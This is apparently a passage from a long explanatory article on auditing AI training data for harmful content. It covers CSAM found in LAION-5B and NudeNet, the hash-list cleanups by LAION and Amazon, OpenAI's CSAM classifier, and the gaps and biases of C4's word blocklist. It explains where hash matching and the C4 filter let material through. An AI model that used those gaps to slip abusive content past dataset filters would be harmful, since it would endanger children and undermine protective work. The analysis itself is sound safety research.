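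The audit also did not trace individual entries into a particular model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that most concerned Thiel, was trained on part of LAION-5B. Thiel told Hendrix that the early versions were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images that LAION had scored as unsafe. Most of the CSAM that the team found was among the images scored as unsafe. The model was therefore very likely trained on some abuse images, but the number is unknown. The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement described popular models as "trained directly on CSAM", which was more definite than the evidence.

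Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, replied that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, then trained them further to reduce unwanted behaviour. It also pointed out that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5, and told The Register that it disagreed with that decision. It would not say whether its subset had contained CSAM. A filter that removed images with high unsafe scores would have removed most of the entries Thiel found, but Stability AI did not describe its filter in enough detail for anyone to check whether it had done so.

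Thiel called for platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures, and estimated that there were thousands of these models. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five recent incidents in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. A model could do that by combining concepts even if its training data had contained no abuse images, so the case for the recommendation did not depend on the CSAM in LAION-5B. Lloyd Richardson, director of information technology at the Canadian centre, doubted that a recall was possible. "We can't take that back," Richardson told O'Brien and Hadero, because many people already had the model on their own computers.

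### The takedown and the dispute over notice

LAION withdrew both LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's study came out. It called the withdrawal temporary and planned to bring the datasets back in the second half of January. The cleaned version of LAION-5B did not appear until 30 August 2024.

People who had already downloaded the dataset received conflicting instructions. LAION, which had spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, announced that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of any CSAM in the data, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. In January 2024 Dewight Kramer, chief information security officer at the University of California's Riverside campus, asked staff with a copy to report it, stop using it and not attempt to delete or modify it (Kramer 2024, *Report the storage or usage of a corrupted research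 dataset (LAION-5B)*). He assured them that they were not at fault. Thiel said that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among almost six billion on a set of hard drives, since it was written with deliberate possession in mind.

LAION accepted the findings but objected to how it had learned of them. In August 2024, it wrote that it first heard about the study from Bloomberg, one day before publication. It argued that Stanford should have followed the common computer security practice of telling the responsible organisation about a flaw and giving it time to fix the problem before telling the public. LAION wrote that Stanford had known of the links for weeks or even months, during which people could still download them.

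Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that the team had not contacted LAION before the release, and said the study was not meant as "some kind of gotcha". Gizmodo reported that LAION took the dataset down after receiving an embargoed copy of the study. Both accounts can be true if LAION got the copy from a journalist.

LAION has a fair point about timing, since it withdrew its datasets on the day it heard and would probably have done so sooner if it had been warned earlier. But it had received other warnings. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April, and the person who brought Thiel the first entries had already failed to get anyone to act. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, had told Bloomberg earlier in the year that he knew of no CSAM in LAION-5B, though he admitted he had not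 reviewed the data in great depth.

Stanford had also reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which can ask websites to remove the images. Removing an image at its source protects victims even when someone already has a copy of the dataset, whereas LAION's withdrawal affected only new downloads from places it controlled. That is a good reason to contact the child protection bodies first, but it doesn't explain why the team could not have told LAION as well, and 404 Media's article gives no reason.

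### Why deleting the links would have published them

An early warning would have had to include advice on what to do next, because the obvious fix was dangerous. At the start of the project, Thiel expected the team to find the abuse images, have them removed from the dataset and consider the problem solved. The way people store and share datasets made this much harder.

LAION-5B was hosted in repositories that use Git, a system that keeps every earlier version of a file and can show exactly what changed between any two of them. If LAION had deleted 3,000 links from the dataset and uploaded the new version, anyone could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of those links, nearly all of them leading to suspected abuse images. This would have taken a few seconds, whereas a child protection expert would have needed months to find the same links by searching the dataset.

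Erasing the version history would not have solved this, because many people had downloaded the original dataset and could have compared their copy with the new release. Thiel was also unsure whether publishing such a list, even as a by-product of cleaning up, would have been legal.

If a dataset's maintainers delete tens of millions of other entries along with a few thousand abuse links, comparing the old and new versions no longer identifies those links. LAION did this in 2024. The dataset loses many harmless images, however, and someone has to choose a removal rule that doesn't single out the worst images. Thiel suggested similar broad cuts, such as removing all sexually explicit material or all images of children.

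By the time the study came out, Thiel had gone further and told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps some copies kept for research. The study recommended, as IT World Canada reported, that datasets this large should ideally stay in research settings and that models for the public should use smaller collections from better-known sources. For new datasets, it advised developers to check images against hash lists as they collect them. This avoids the problem with version histories, because a link that never enters the dataset leaves no trace in them.

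Thiel suspected that other image generators had similar material in their training data and wanted developers to open those datasets to similar audits. Developers have mostly become less open instead. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, a 2026 study of another LAION tool, notes that Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion but described the data for its 2024 model only as varied, including "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The study suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may be one reason for the secrecy. Outsiders cannot run Thiel's checks from such a description, because it includes no links to submit or hashes to compare.

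## Cleaning with lists of known images: Re-LAION-5B, Amazon and NudeNet

LAION spent eight months cleaning LAION-5B and released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It mainly used lists of hashes of known abuse images, which let a dataset's maker delete those images without opening them. In 2025 Amazon scanned the web data for its own models in a similar way, and Canadian analysts searched NudeNet, a much smaller dataset that researchers use to train nudity detectors. All three searches could find only images that somebody had already catalogued. LAION and Amazon made opposite choices about how close a match had to be, and their results show the drawbacks of each.

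### Exact and approximate matching

To build a hash list, an analyst at a child-protection body views each image once and records the hashes of those judged illegal. The body can share the list because nobody can turn an exact hash back into a picture. LAION only had to compare the lists with the exact hashes it had stored for its own images in early 2023. Some lists also contain hashes of web addresses, which identify a link even if it now leads to a different file.

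Two different files practically never share an exact hash by accident, so exact matching raises almost no false alarms unless the list contains mistakes. But it misses altered copies of listed images.

With perceptual hashes, the program measures the distance between two hashes and reports a match if it is no greater than a threshold t:

match if distance(image hash, listed hash) ≤ t

Raising t catches copies that have been altered more heavily, but it also catches unrelated images with similar patterns. The number of false alarms grows with the size of the dataset. If a harmless image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling within t of any hash on the list, a scan of 5 billion images wrongly flags about 500,000.

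| Method | Resized or re-saved copies | Heavily edited copies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Misses them | Misses them | Almost none |
| Perceptual hash, strict threshold | Catches most | Misses most | Few |
| Perceptual hash, loose threshold | Catches nearly all | Catches some | Many |

### What 16.2 million hashes found in LAION-5B

LAION obtained hashes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, and David Thiel, who had led the Stanford audit. The two child-protection bodies together supplied 16.2 million hashes. LAION removed 2,236 links, counting those matched by more than one list only once. It says these include the 1,008 links that outside bodies had validated for Stanford.

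| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B | Share of the 2,236 links removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian centre | 14 million | 1,129 | 50% |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 | 0.8% |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 | 77% |

The matches add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the number of links removed, because the lists overlapped.

LAION already had a partnership with the IWF before it began the clean-up. In February 2024 the IWF gave it 1.5 million image hashes, which matched 11 entries. A month later LAION received a larger set covering more categories of image, which added six matches, plus one from a hashed web address. If LAION had stopped there, it could have accurately said that it had checked the dataset against 2.2 million hashes from a leading child-protection body, but it would have removed less than 1% of the links it eventually removed.

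The Canadian list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced 63 times as many matches, so the size of the lists does not explain the difference. LAION offers no reason. The Canadian list may contain more of the files found in Common Crawl, because the centre's Project Arachnid also searches the public web. Canadian analysts had also checked images for the Stanford audit a few months earlier, and the centre may have added some of those to its list.

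Thiel's list was tiny by comparison, but his team at Stanford had compiled it by searching LAION-5B itself. The Canadian and IWF lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 came from Thiel's list alone. Some of these were only suspected cases, so the two large lists did not necessarily miss that many real abuse images. Even so, a developer who finds few matches with a standard hash list has learned little about what a targeted search would find.

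### Tens of millions of extra deletions

LAION removed many other entries along with the 2,236 links so that no one could identify those links by comparing the old and new datasets. It released two versions of the new dataset.

For the Re-LAION-5B-research version, LAION deleted entries that had both a very high unsafe score and a caption containing suspicious words it chose on the advice of child-protection organisations. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset. For Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, LAION lowered the unsafe-score cut-off far enough to remove most sexual images, whatever their captions. This removed about 176 million entries, or 3%.

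About one in 29,000 of the 65 million deleted entries was a link that LAION had matched to a hash list. Owners of an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete everything that is missing from the new version. They don't need to know which deletions were suspected abuse images or download the whole dataset again.

LAION reports 5,526,641,167 entries for Re-LAION-5B, roughly 320 million fewer than the 5.85 billion in the original. The drop is much larger than either deletion, and LAION does not explain the rest in its release notes.

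The extra deletions also give some protection against abuse images that are on no list, if those images have high unsafe scores. The research version gives less protection because these deletions also required an entry to fail the caption test, so an unlisted image with an innocent caption would stay in that version however high its score.

LAION's release document appears to contradict itself about how well the cut-off worked. According to the release text, the lowest score among the identified matches was at the cut-off for the research version. But according to the dated log in the same document, Thiel supplied hashes in February 2024 for 92 detected samples that scored below it. The two statements may describe different sets of images. The release text may cover only images that matched LAION's records, while Thiel's samples could include suspected cases, and the log does not include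 the number of the 92 hashes that matched. The release text may also be wrong.

If the 92 hashes matched, LAION deleted those entries regardless of their scores. However, the cut-off would not remove similar images that were on no list. The 92 entries are about 3% of the 3,226 that Stanford suspected, but Thiel's team searched mainly among high-scoring images, so it was less likely to find low-scoring ones. The research-safe version has a lower cut-off, which should remove some of the unlisted images.

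LAION also deleted links unrelated to CSAM. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of them but removed every one it could match.

People who download the images today can also use LAION's stored hashes. If they discard every file whose hash differs from the stored one, they keep only files that LAION compared with the lists.

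### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM that its partners knew of in July 2024. Elsewhere in the release it leaves out that qualification and calls 2,236 an upper limit for suspected CSAM in the whole original dataset. It concludes that the true number is in the range of one to two thousand "and not larger", and that its work "clearly refutes" extrapolations to many thousands.

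LAION's main argument is that many of the 2,236 links are probably dead, because child-protection bodies ask websites to take down the images on their lists. Stanford had validated 1,008 live links using information from the same Canadian centre, and LAION infers that the other 1,228 were very likely dead.

Many of the 1,228 links were probably dead, but the subtraction does not establish this. The Stanford team examined only about 0.5% of the entries, so some of the links may have been live ones that it never tested, or that it suspected but nobody confirmed. A link that was dead in 2024 may also have worked in 2022, when developers were downloading images to train the first models.

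The bound also excludes unreported images and altered copies that were not themselves on a list. In 2023, LAION could not have computed a useful hash for an image that was no longer at its URL.

The figure of 2,236 therefore counts only the entries that matched the lists LAION held in July 2024. The total amount of CSAM in LAION-5B could be higher, since the lists cover only known files, or lower, since some of Stanford's suspected entries may have been harmless or legal. LAION is right that nobody has directly counted many thousands of abuse images in the dataset, but its search cannot refute Thiel's guess, which included unknown files. The partial overlap between the lists gives a better way to estimate the total, but it requires further assumptions.

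Hash lists also keep growing. Re-LAION-5B could contain images added to the lists since July 2024, and LAION would have to repeat the comparison to find them.

### Amazon's million flags

Amazon scanned its own data, so this was not an independent audit, but few large companies have published figures on abuse images in their training data. In a letter to Charles Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that in 2025 it had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in public web data. It removed all of them before training its models and reported them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

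Amazon chose to accept many false alarms. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. A threshold implies approximate matching, so Amazon presumably compared perceptual hashes, though it has not described the tool.

Only one flag in 251 was correct, a precision of 0.4%. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in 1,800. Precision was low despite this low error rate because abuse images were so rare.

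The false alarms did almost no harm to the dataset, because Amazon lost only about a million harmless items out of billions. But they burdened NCMEC, which received a report for every flag before Amazon had checked the matches. A loose threshold makes sense for deciding what to delete, but reporting to a child-protection body requires a stricter one, or a person to check the matches first.

### How the public misread the first figure

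The reports first attracted attention in July 2025, when The New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. In all of 2024 it had received 67,000. The headline described AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, and politicians and other journalists repeated the claim for months.

Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and none of Amazon's concerned AI-generated images. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026), traces the mistake partly to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Some companies tick it for AI-generated images, others for written requests for such images. Amazon ticked it for photographs it had found in training data. The newspaper issued a correction the day after its story, but Techdirt's *Six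 Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the correction added only a mention of attempts to create material with AI and omitted the scanning of training data.

On 29 January 2026, Bloomberg explained where the reports came from. They were misread a second time that same day, when Pfefferkorn wrote in a letter that all 380,000 were matches to known abuse images of real victims. An update the next day acknowledged that many were probably not CSAM. If the share of real cases was the same in the first half of 2025 as in the whole year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports were genuine.

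NCMEC complained that it could do little even with the genuine reports. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had not supplied the file, its hash or any information about where the match came from. Without a web address, NCMEC cannot ask a website to take an image down. It also said it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

Amazon replied that its scanning of training data could not provide the same detail as its consumer services. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that a spokesperson did not explain how the company had obtained the data or why it lacked the information NCMEC needed. The article also reported that Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. By April, Amazon had identified addresses for the confirmed images "where available" and passed them on, so it could recover at least some of the missing information.

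Amazon has not published most of what an outsider would need to check the scan. It has not disclosed the hash lists, the threshold or the exact number of items scanned, and its own reviewers decided which flags were correct. Amazon says changes made in 2026 have substantially reduced the false positive rate, but gives no new rate. If it did this by tightening the threshold, the scanner will also miss more altered copies. Adding a second check after the first match instead may have avoided most of that loss.

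The figures are also a poor basis for comparing Amazon's data with other companies'. NCMEC told Bloomberg that other companies made very few AI-related reports, but a company that does not scan its training data will find nothing there to report. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from a non-profit that builds free online safety tools, likewise notes that child-safety statistics in general depend on how much companies detect and report as well as on how much abuse material exists.

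### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

LAION-5B and Amazon's web data covered every kind of subject, whereas NudeNet's creators collected more than 700,000 images specifically for nudity detection, from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography websites. Canadian analysts examined the dataset, which had been available for download since June 2019, and published their findings in October 2025.

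The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that its analysts knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The analysts used image matching and then reviewed the results by hand. They did not search for abuse material that was new to the centre, so these numbers are also probably too low.

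About one image in 1,000 in NudeNet was on the centre's list of known or suspected cases, compared with one entry in 2.6 million that matched a hash list in LAION-5B. The Canadian figure also includes harmful images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but this difference cannot explain a gap of more than two thousandfold. If only images of known victims are counted, the rate in NudeNet is still about 450 times as high. Abuse images are far more likely to appear in a collection of nude pictures from sites where anyone can post than in a general crawl of the web, even if the collection is small.

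The dataset was small enough to check easily. Scanning 700,000 images at five queries a second, the rate PhotoDNA allowed Thiel's team, would take about 39 hours, compared with 37 years for LAION-5B. Yet the smaller dataset circulated for six years before the centre published its analysis. The centre's Lloyd Richardson called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable".

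By then NudeNet had become a common research tool. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Researchers who downloaded the images may have unknowingly possessed illegal material. Those who used only the classifier did not receive the images, but they relied on a safety tool trained partly on photographs of abused children.

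The centre sent a removal notice to the website that distributed the dataset, and the identified images are no longer available there. It also recommended that university ethics boards ask where the data for AI projects comes from. Many boards concentrate on research that recruits participants, so they can easily miss a project that downloads an existing dataset.

### Detecting images that are on no list

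Finding an uncatalogued image requires a classifier, and until late 2026 developers of CSAM classifiers published little about how well their tools worked. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a new classifier with a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. ROOST calls it the first model card for a CSAM classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with NCMEC's help, on restricted data from past cases. The classifier gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

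The card breaks down the classifier's recall by the recorded race of the person pictured. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught between 84.5% and 90.3% of the abuse images for most groups, but only 61.3% of those tagged as Black. If the test images resemble those on the web, a dataset cleaned with this classifier would keep nearly four in ten of the unlisted abuse images of Black children, compared with one to two in ten for most other groups.

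Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and suspect that other classifiers have similar gaps. Outsiders cannot check this because the other developers do not publish comparable results. The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated its new classifier on images uploaded by users. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its previous tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, which means higher precision with roughly the same recall.

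Several companies tried the classifier before its release. At fal, which runs image generators for other businesses, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. That is 180 times the precision of Amazon's scan, but the two figures measure different things. Amazon counted every match above a deliberately loose threshold in a general collection of web pages, while fal counted only high-confidence flags on a service where abuse may be much more common. ROOST notes the card's warning that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

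Suppose a web dataset of a billion images includes 1,000 abuse images that are on no list. A classifier with a recall of 90% would find 900 of them and miss 100. If it also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless images, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. With a recall of 61%, it would miss 390 abuse images and produce just as many false alarms.

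A dataset's maker could delete all 100,000 harmless images without much loss, but reviewing them would be harder. OpenAI offers the classifier free only to organisations it approves, which must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. That condition suits a company with a safety team but may exclude a small non-profit such as LAION, whose researchers do not inspect individual images.

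Small organisations now have better access to hash matching than they did when LAION built its datasets. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists an IWF matching service that requires little technical expertise and is open to eligible small businesses and start-ups. It also says that NCMEC now offers a list of known AI-generated abuse images alongside its older lists.

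Independent figures on how well these tools work are still lacking. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared testing of CSAM detectors by outsiders, and ROOST has begun a research project on their accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff. Until results are available, anyone estimating what remains in an image dataset must rely largely on recall figures from the company that built the classifier.

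## C4's word blocklist: what it removed and what it left

C4's makers filtered pages with a word blocklist, a much simpler tool than hash matching. They dropped any page in the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot that contained a word on the list. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues studied the pages the list had removed. In 2023, reporters at The Washington Post looked for offensive material among the pages that remained.

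### A list made for search suggestions

C4's blocklist came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) contains terms that Shutterstock keeps out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. The staff chose them by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answer was subjective and invited the public to add more words.

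C4's filter removed any page containing the word "sex", whether the page was pornography, a biology lesson or a court ruling. Blocking the same word does less harm in autocomplete, because a customer can still type it when the search box doesn't suggest it.

*9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023) describes an interview with one of C4's creators that helps explain the choice of blocklist. Nine engineers were developing the T5 language model, and none of them was in charge of the data. Google's lawyers had to approve anything the team published, so the engineers could not use Google's own crawl of the web or release their own exclusion list. They were also reluctant to decide what counted as good web content. Using a public list that somebody else had written avoided both problems, and the creator called it "the best bad option".

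The engineers chose the list quickly for one project, but other teams reused the data. According to Orr, C4 later supplied 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, another Google language model.

The lawyers did not let the team release C4 itself, only the code for building it. Running that code costs thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, ran it and released the result for anyone to download. Outside auditors of C4 examine this re-creation, which may differ in small ways from the copy Google used to train T5.

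### How the filter checks a page

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* has a revision history that includes one version of the filter's code. It goes through a page line by line:

1. It throws away any line that doesn't end in punctuation or has fewer than three words.
2. It puts each remaining line into lower case and looks for listed words that have a non-letter on both sides.
3. If it finds one, it drops the whole page. Otherwise it keeps the line and moves on to the next.

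The non-letter condition prevents some false matches, such as "sex" in "Essex", where a letter comes right before the listed word. It also lets through plurals and other endings unless the list includes them separately, and it misses a listed word at the start of a line because no character comes before it.

The filter usually discards titles, menus and tags before it checks for listed words, because they rarely end in a full stop. A page with an obscene title can therefore stay in the dataset if its sentences contain no listed word. The filter never checks the web address.

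### How much the list removed

Dodge and colleagues published three versions of the corpus: the unfiltered English pages, C4 without the blocklist, and C4 with it. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the blocklist.

| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21.2% |
| Compressed size | 380 GB | 305 GB | 19.7% |
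| Average tokens per page | 501 | 427 | 14.7% |

The exact page counts on Hugging Face's card differ slightly and give a reduction of 7.3%. By either count, the list removed about one page in 13 but more than a fifth of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens (42 billion divided by 30 million), over three times as many as the pages that stayed.

Length matters because a single word is enough to remove a page, and a longer page has more chances to contain one. If each token has a small probability p of being a listed word, and a page has n tokens, then:

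chance of removal = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a listed word. The chance of removal is then 4% for a page of 427 tokens, 13% for a page of 1,400 and 63% for a document of 10,000. The real relationship is less regular because listed words cluster on certain pages. Other causes, such as long erotic stories, may also explain some of the difference in length. But the rule is clearly more likely to remove long texts such as novels, legal judgments and forum threads, where one rude word among thousands is weak evidence about the whole.

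The 30 million pages are those that only the blocklist removed. The list must have rejected more than 30 million, because the word check in the published code runs before the steps that remove duplicates and pages in other languages. The additional pages would have failed a later check anyway.

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of the pages the list had removed. They represented each page by its most distinctive words and grouped the pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters, using a standard algorithm called k-means. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics.

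The other 69% of removals were not necessarily mistakes. The list also targeted slurs, so a racist rant in a political cluster was correctly removed. Some pages in the non-sexual clusters may also have been sexual, since the researchers described whole clusters and did not label each page. But the sample covers a wide range of ordinary subjects, so a large share of the roughly 20 million removed pages outside the sexual clusters was probably harmless.

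The researchers then looked at 22 groups of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

A PMI above zero means that the list removed pages with that term more often than average. The highest values were for "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", well above those for racial and ethnic terms. The high value for "heterosexual" suggests that the list removed some pages because they discussed sexuality in general, since writing about any orientation is likely to include the word "sex".

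Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The sample probably had 50 pages for each word, since the percentages would then equal 11 and 18 pages. With samples that small, the true shares could range from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

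This check is often cited as evidence against the list, and it does show that the list removed harmless pages about gay people. But most of the removed pages with these words, 78% and 64%, were sexual or offensive, the kind of page C4's makers wanted to remove. Both words are common labels in pornography.

### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues classified pages by dialect because they thought it neither feasible nor ethical to guess each author's identity. They used an existing model that estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or an "other" category, and gave each page the most likely label.

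| Label | Share of pages that the list removed | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

On these figures, a page in African American English was nearly seven times as likely to be removed as one in White-aligned English. One plausible reason is that the list includes a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use without hostility, and the filter applies regardless of who is speaking or to whom.

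Most of C4's shortage of African American English existed before the blocklist was applied, either in what Common Crawl had collected or in what the other filters kept. If 0.07% of the final 365 million pages are labeled African American English, that is about 255,000 pages. Adding back the 42% of such pages that the list removed gives about 440,000, or only about one in 900 of the 395 million pages present before the blocklist.

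The 42% also depends heavily on the dialect model, which was trained on 60 million tweets. Its developers matched the places the tweets were sent from to US census data on race and ethnicity, so the model learned which words are common in tweets from areas where many Black people live. Those words are an imperfect guide to dialect and a weaker one to a writer's race. Tweets are also short and informal, while C4 consists of web pages with at least five sentences.

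Two kinds of error could inflate the gap. If the model associates slang and swearing with African American English, it will give that label to pages full of swear words regardless of who wrote them, and the blocklist will remove many of those pages. The label is also so rare that even a low error rate could account for a large share of the pages that carry it. Mislabelling one in 2,000 of the White-aligned pages would add about 190,000 pages, over 40% of all those the model labelled as African American English.

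Dodge and colleagues do not report how accurate the model is on web pages. The list probably did remove a higher share of text in minority dialects, since the reclaimed slur alone would have that effect, but the exact ratio is unreliable. Their method does not support their reference to documents "associated with Black and Hispanic authors".

The C4 creator whom Orr interviewed said that the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

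### What The Washington Post found in the rest

In April 2023 The Washington Post published an analysis of the websites in C4, done with researchers at the Allen Institute. The reporters began with the 1,000 largest sites, but as they explain in Storybench, these accounted for only 8% of the text. They then obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains, which they reduced to 15.1 million by merging mobile and foreign-language versions of the same site. A web analytics company helped them categorize about 10 million of these, and most of the rest had gone offline. They ranked the categorized sites by the number of tokens each had contributed.

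The reporters found hundreds of pornographic websites. They also found Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, ranked 27,505th; Kiwi Farms, a site known for harassing transgender people, ranked 378,986th; and 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users have organised harassment campaigns, ranked 4,339,889th.

The article also includes a searchable table of each site's share of the tokens in C4. Later token counts make it possible to roughly estimate a site's contribution from its rank. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted the tokens from every domain in C4 and found that the top 1% of domains each contributed more than 137,000. Stormfront ranks well within that group, so C4 probably contains at least a novel's worth of text from the forum. 4chan's rank implies fewer than 4,000 tokens, or a few pages. Finding a notorious site in the table is therefore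 weak evidence of how much of its text a model would be trained on.

Sites like these could get through because C4's makers had no list of banned sites and filtered each page only by the words in its sentences. A white supremacist who avoids slurs can write pages of propaganda without using a listed word. A pornographic site may also have pages that contain nothing explicit, such as its terms of service or a description of its history.

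The Post also defined troubling content more broadly than C4's makers did. Its article mentions conspiracy theories, a Russian state broadcaster and an anti-government militia. The makers tried to remove obscene and offensive language, not false or extreme opinions. That choice can reasonably be criticized, but the presence of those sites doesn't mean the blocklist failed at its intended task. The pornographic sites are stronger evidence of failure, though the reporters counted sites rather than explicit pages.

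### How a banned word could survive

The Post's reporters found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, a word they say is on the blocklist. If the filter had worked as its makers described, there should have been almost none.

The gaps in the published code can't easily account for so many. A page would have to use "swastika" only at the start of lines, and few pages that discuss the symbol would do that. Plurals probably don't explain it either. The count came from the Allen Institute for AI's full-text search service, which uses a standard indexing method, according to its search page for C4. That method treats "swastika" and "swastikas" as different words, so a search for the singular would not count the plural.

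Other evidence suggests that the filter worked very well on most of its list. Elazar and colleagues searched the filtered version of C4 for a separate collection of offensive words. Excluding words that refer to minority groups, they found 47 uses, compared with 236 million in OSCAR, another Common Crawl corpus with a similar number of documents. If even one in 1,000 of the 30 million removed pages had contained its only listed word at the start of a line, a filter that missed words in that position would have kept about 30,000 of them. The Allen Institute may therefore have used code without this gap.

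Web addresses could also explain some of the 72,000 hits for "swastika", but they seem unlikely to explain them all. The search page covers both the text and the address of each web page, while the filter checked only the text, so an article with the word only in its address could pass the filter and still appear in the results. But most articles with the word in their address would also use it in their text, and the filter would have removed them.

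The reporters may have searched a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the blocklist. The Allen Institute hosts two such versions, and neither the Post's article nor the account in Storybench identifies which version the search service used. The domain list seems to come from the fully filtered version, since Elazar and colleagues counted 15,668,300 domains in that version, which matches the Post's 15.7 million. But the word count came from a different tool, which may have covered different data.

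The same search service returned more than 200 million hits for the copyright symbol, according to the Post, which also suggests that it searched the unfiltered version of C4. In the filtered version, that would be more than one hit for every two pages. This seems high, because copyright notices usually appear in page footers, and C4's filters delete many footers for being repetitive or lacking a full stop. In the unfiltered version of 1.1 billion pages, it would be about one for every five or six pages, which is easier to believe. This is weak evidence, because some pages contain many copyright symbols.

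"Swastika" may also have been missing from the list when the Allen Institute built its copy, which would have let the word through the filter. Shutterstock's list accepted additions from the public, and the filter downloads the list each time it runs, so runs at different times could have used different versions. Elazar and colleagues found 158,000 offensive mentions of minority groups in the filtered version, presumably because the list did not include the terms used.

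The code also changed over time. TensorFlow, Google's software library, lists five versions of C4, all without release notes. A Dutch adaptation on Hugging Face catches words at the start of a line and checks the whole page before it discards anything. People who say they ran the C4 filter may therefore have applied somewhat different rules.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the search used a less filtered version, but there isn't enough published evidence to be sure. Anyone with the filtered version could check by counting "swastika" in the page text alone. Until someone publishes that count, the figure of 72,000 is poor evidence that a blocklist lets through the words on it, though Orr and others have repeated it as an example of the filter's failure.

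### Why the share it caught is still unknown

Dodge and colleagues measured how much acceptable text the blocklist removed but did not count the offensive pages it left behind. The Post counted some of what was left, such as hundreds of pornographic websites, but gave no total to compare it with. Neither audit therefore shows the blocklist's recall, the share of offensive pages it removed.

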